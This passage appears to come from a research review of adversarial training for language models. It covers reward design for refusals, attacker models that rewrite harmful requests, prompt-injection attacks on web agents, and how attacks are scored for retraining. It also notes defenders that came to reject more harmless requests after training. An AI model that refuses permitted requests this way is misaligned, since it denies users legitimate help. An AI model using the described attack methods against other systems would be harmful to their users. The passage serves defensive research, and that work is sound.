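Responses with a positive $A_i$ become more likely, and those with a negative $A_i$ become less likely. Suppose a safe refusal earns 2 and a harmful answer −2. If the defender refuses in six of eight responses, each refusal has an $A_i$ of 0.58 and each harmful answer −1.73. But if all eight responses are harmful, the numerator is zero for each, and the defender learns nothing from the attack. The algorithm implicitly favours attacks that work only some of the time, whereas ranking by loss would favour those that always work. Supervised training on good responses, as with Gemini, avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to find a good response by chance.

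The refusal reward also depends on whether the original request was harmful, even though the attacker may have rewritten it. If a harmful request is rewritten into a harmless one, the defender still loses reward for answering it. Image testing has the same problem when a generated image inherits the label of its original, but here no perturbation budget keeps the meaning close to the original.

The refusal reward is meant to stop the defender from refusing everything. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) reports a milder form of this problem after one round of fine-tuning. The models were more robust to new attacks from the same generator, but they also rejected slightly more harmless requests because the training examples were all harmful. Wen and colleagues report that their method improved safety without reducing helpfulness, but by default the same classifier supplied the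 training rewards and judged the results, as in MART.

*IH-Challenge* (2026) addresses the judging problem with tasks that a program can grade. Fine-tuning GPT-5-Mini on these tasks while generating new attacks made it better at following the right instructions when instructions conflict, including under unfamiliar attacks. The paper warns that training an attacker and a defender together without such grading may cause both to drift from the real goal.

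*DACE* (2026) adds novelty to the attacker's score by rewarding attacks that use strategies the attacker hasn't covered yet. This is similar to neuron coverage, but it counts kinds of attack instead of neurons. *DACE* also mixes previously dangerous attacks into each training batch so that the defender stays resistant to them.

### Comparisons with a control

Two studies from autumn 2026 help separate the effect of adversarial training from that of other training. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) measures how often a web agent completes its task when an attacker tries to inject instructions. The original agent completed 41.8% of tasks, one trained for general capability completed 46.5%, and one trained for robustness completed 49.5%. General training alone therefore achieved more than half of the improvement, and robustness training added only about three points. The final agent's completion rate was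 still 32 points lower with an attack than without.

*CoER* (2026) reports a much larger effect. It tested finished defenders against six frozen attackers, so its results are not hard to interpret in the way MART's are, where both models were changing. The attacks succeeded 0.2% to 0.5% of the time against defenders trained with the full method, compared with 15% to 31% against defenders given continued reinforcement learning but no supervised fine-tuning. This fits the weakness in the reward formula above, though the supervised examples may have helped in other ways. Because the attackers were frozen, an attacker trained against the finished defender might succeed more often.

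### No score based on measured gain

No published study appears to score individual attacks on a language model by how much robustness the model gains from retraining on them, which is the value $V$ defined at the start. Developers choose attacks that succeed, that produce responses a classifier rates as harmful, or that use a new strategy. *AutoRed* (2025) fine-tuned a model on a random sample of 2,000 attacks. The model improved most on prompts similar in style to those attacks, and attack success also fell by 25.2% on an unrelated set.

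MART comes closest to measuring $V$, because it retrained the target on attacks from several generators and compared the target's safety on the same held-out prompts. The comparison shows which generator helped this target most, but not which of that generator's attacks were worth training on. The generator whose attacks succeeded most often at first was not the one that helped most, so attack success alone is an unreliable guide to the gain from retraining.
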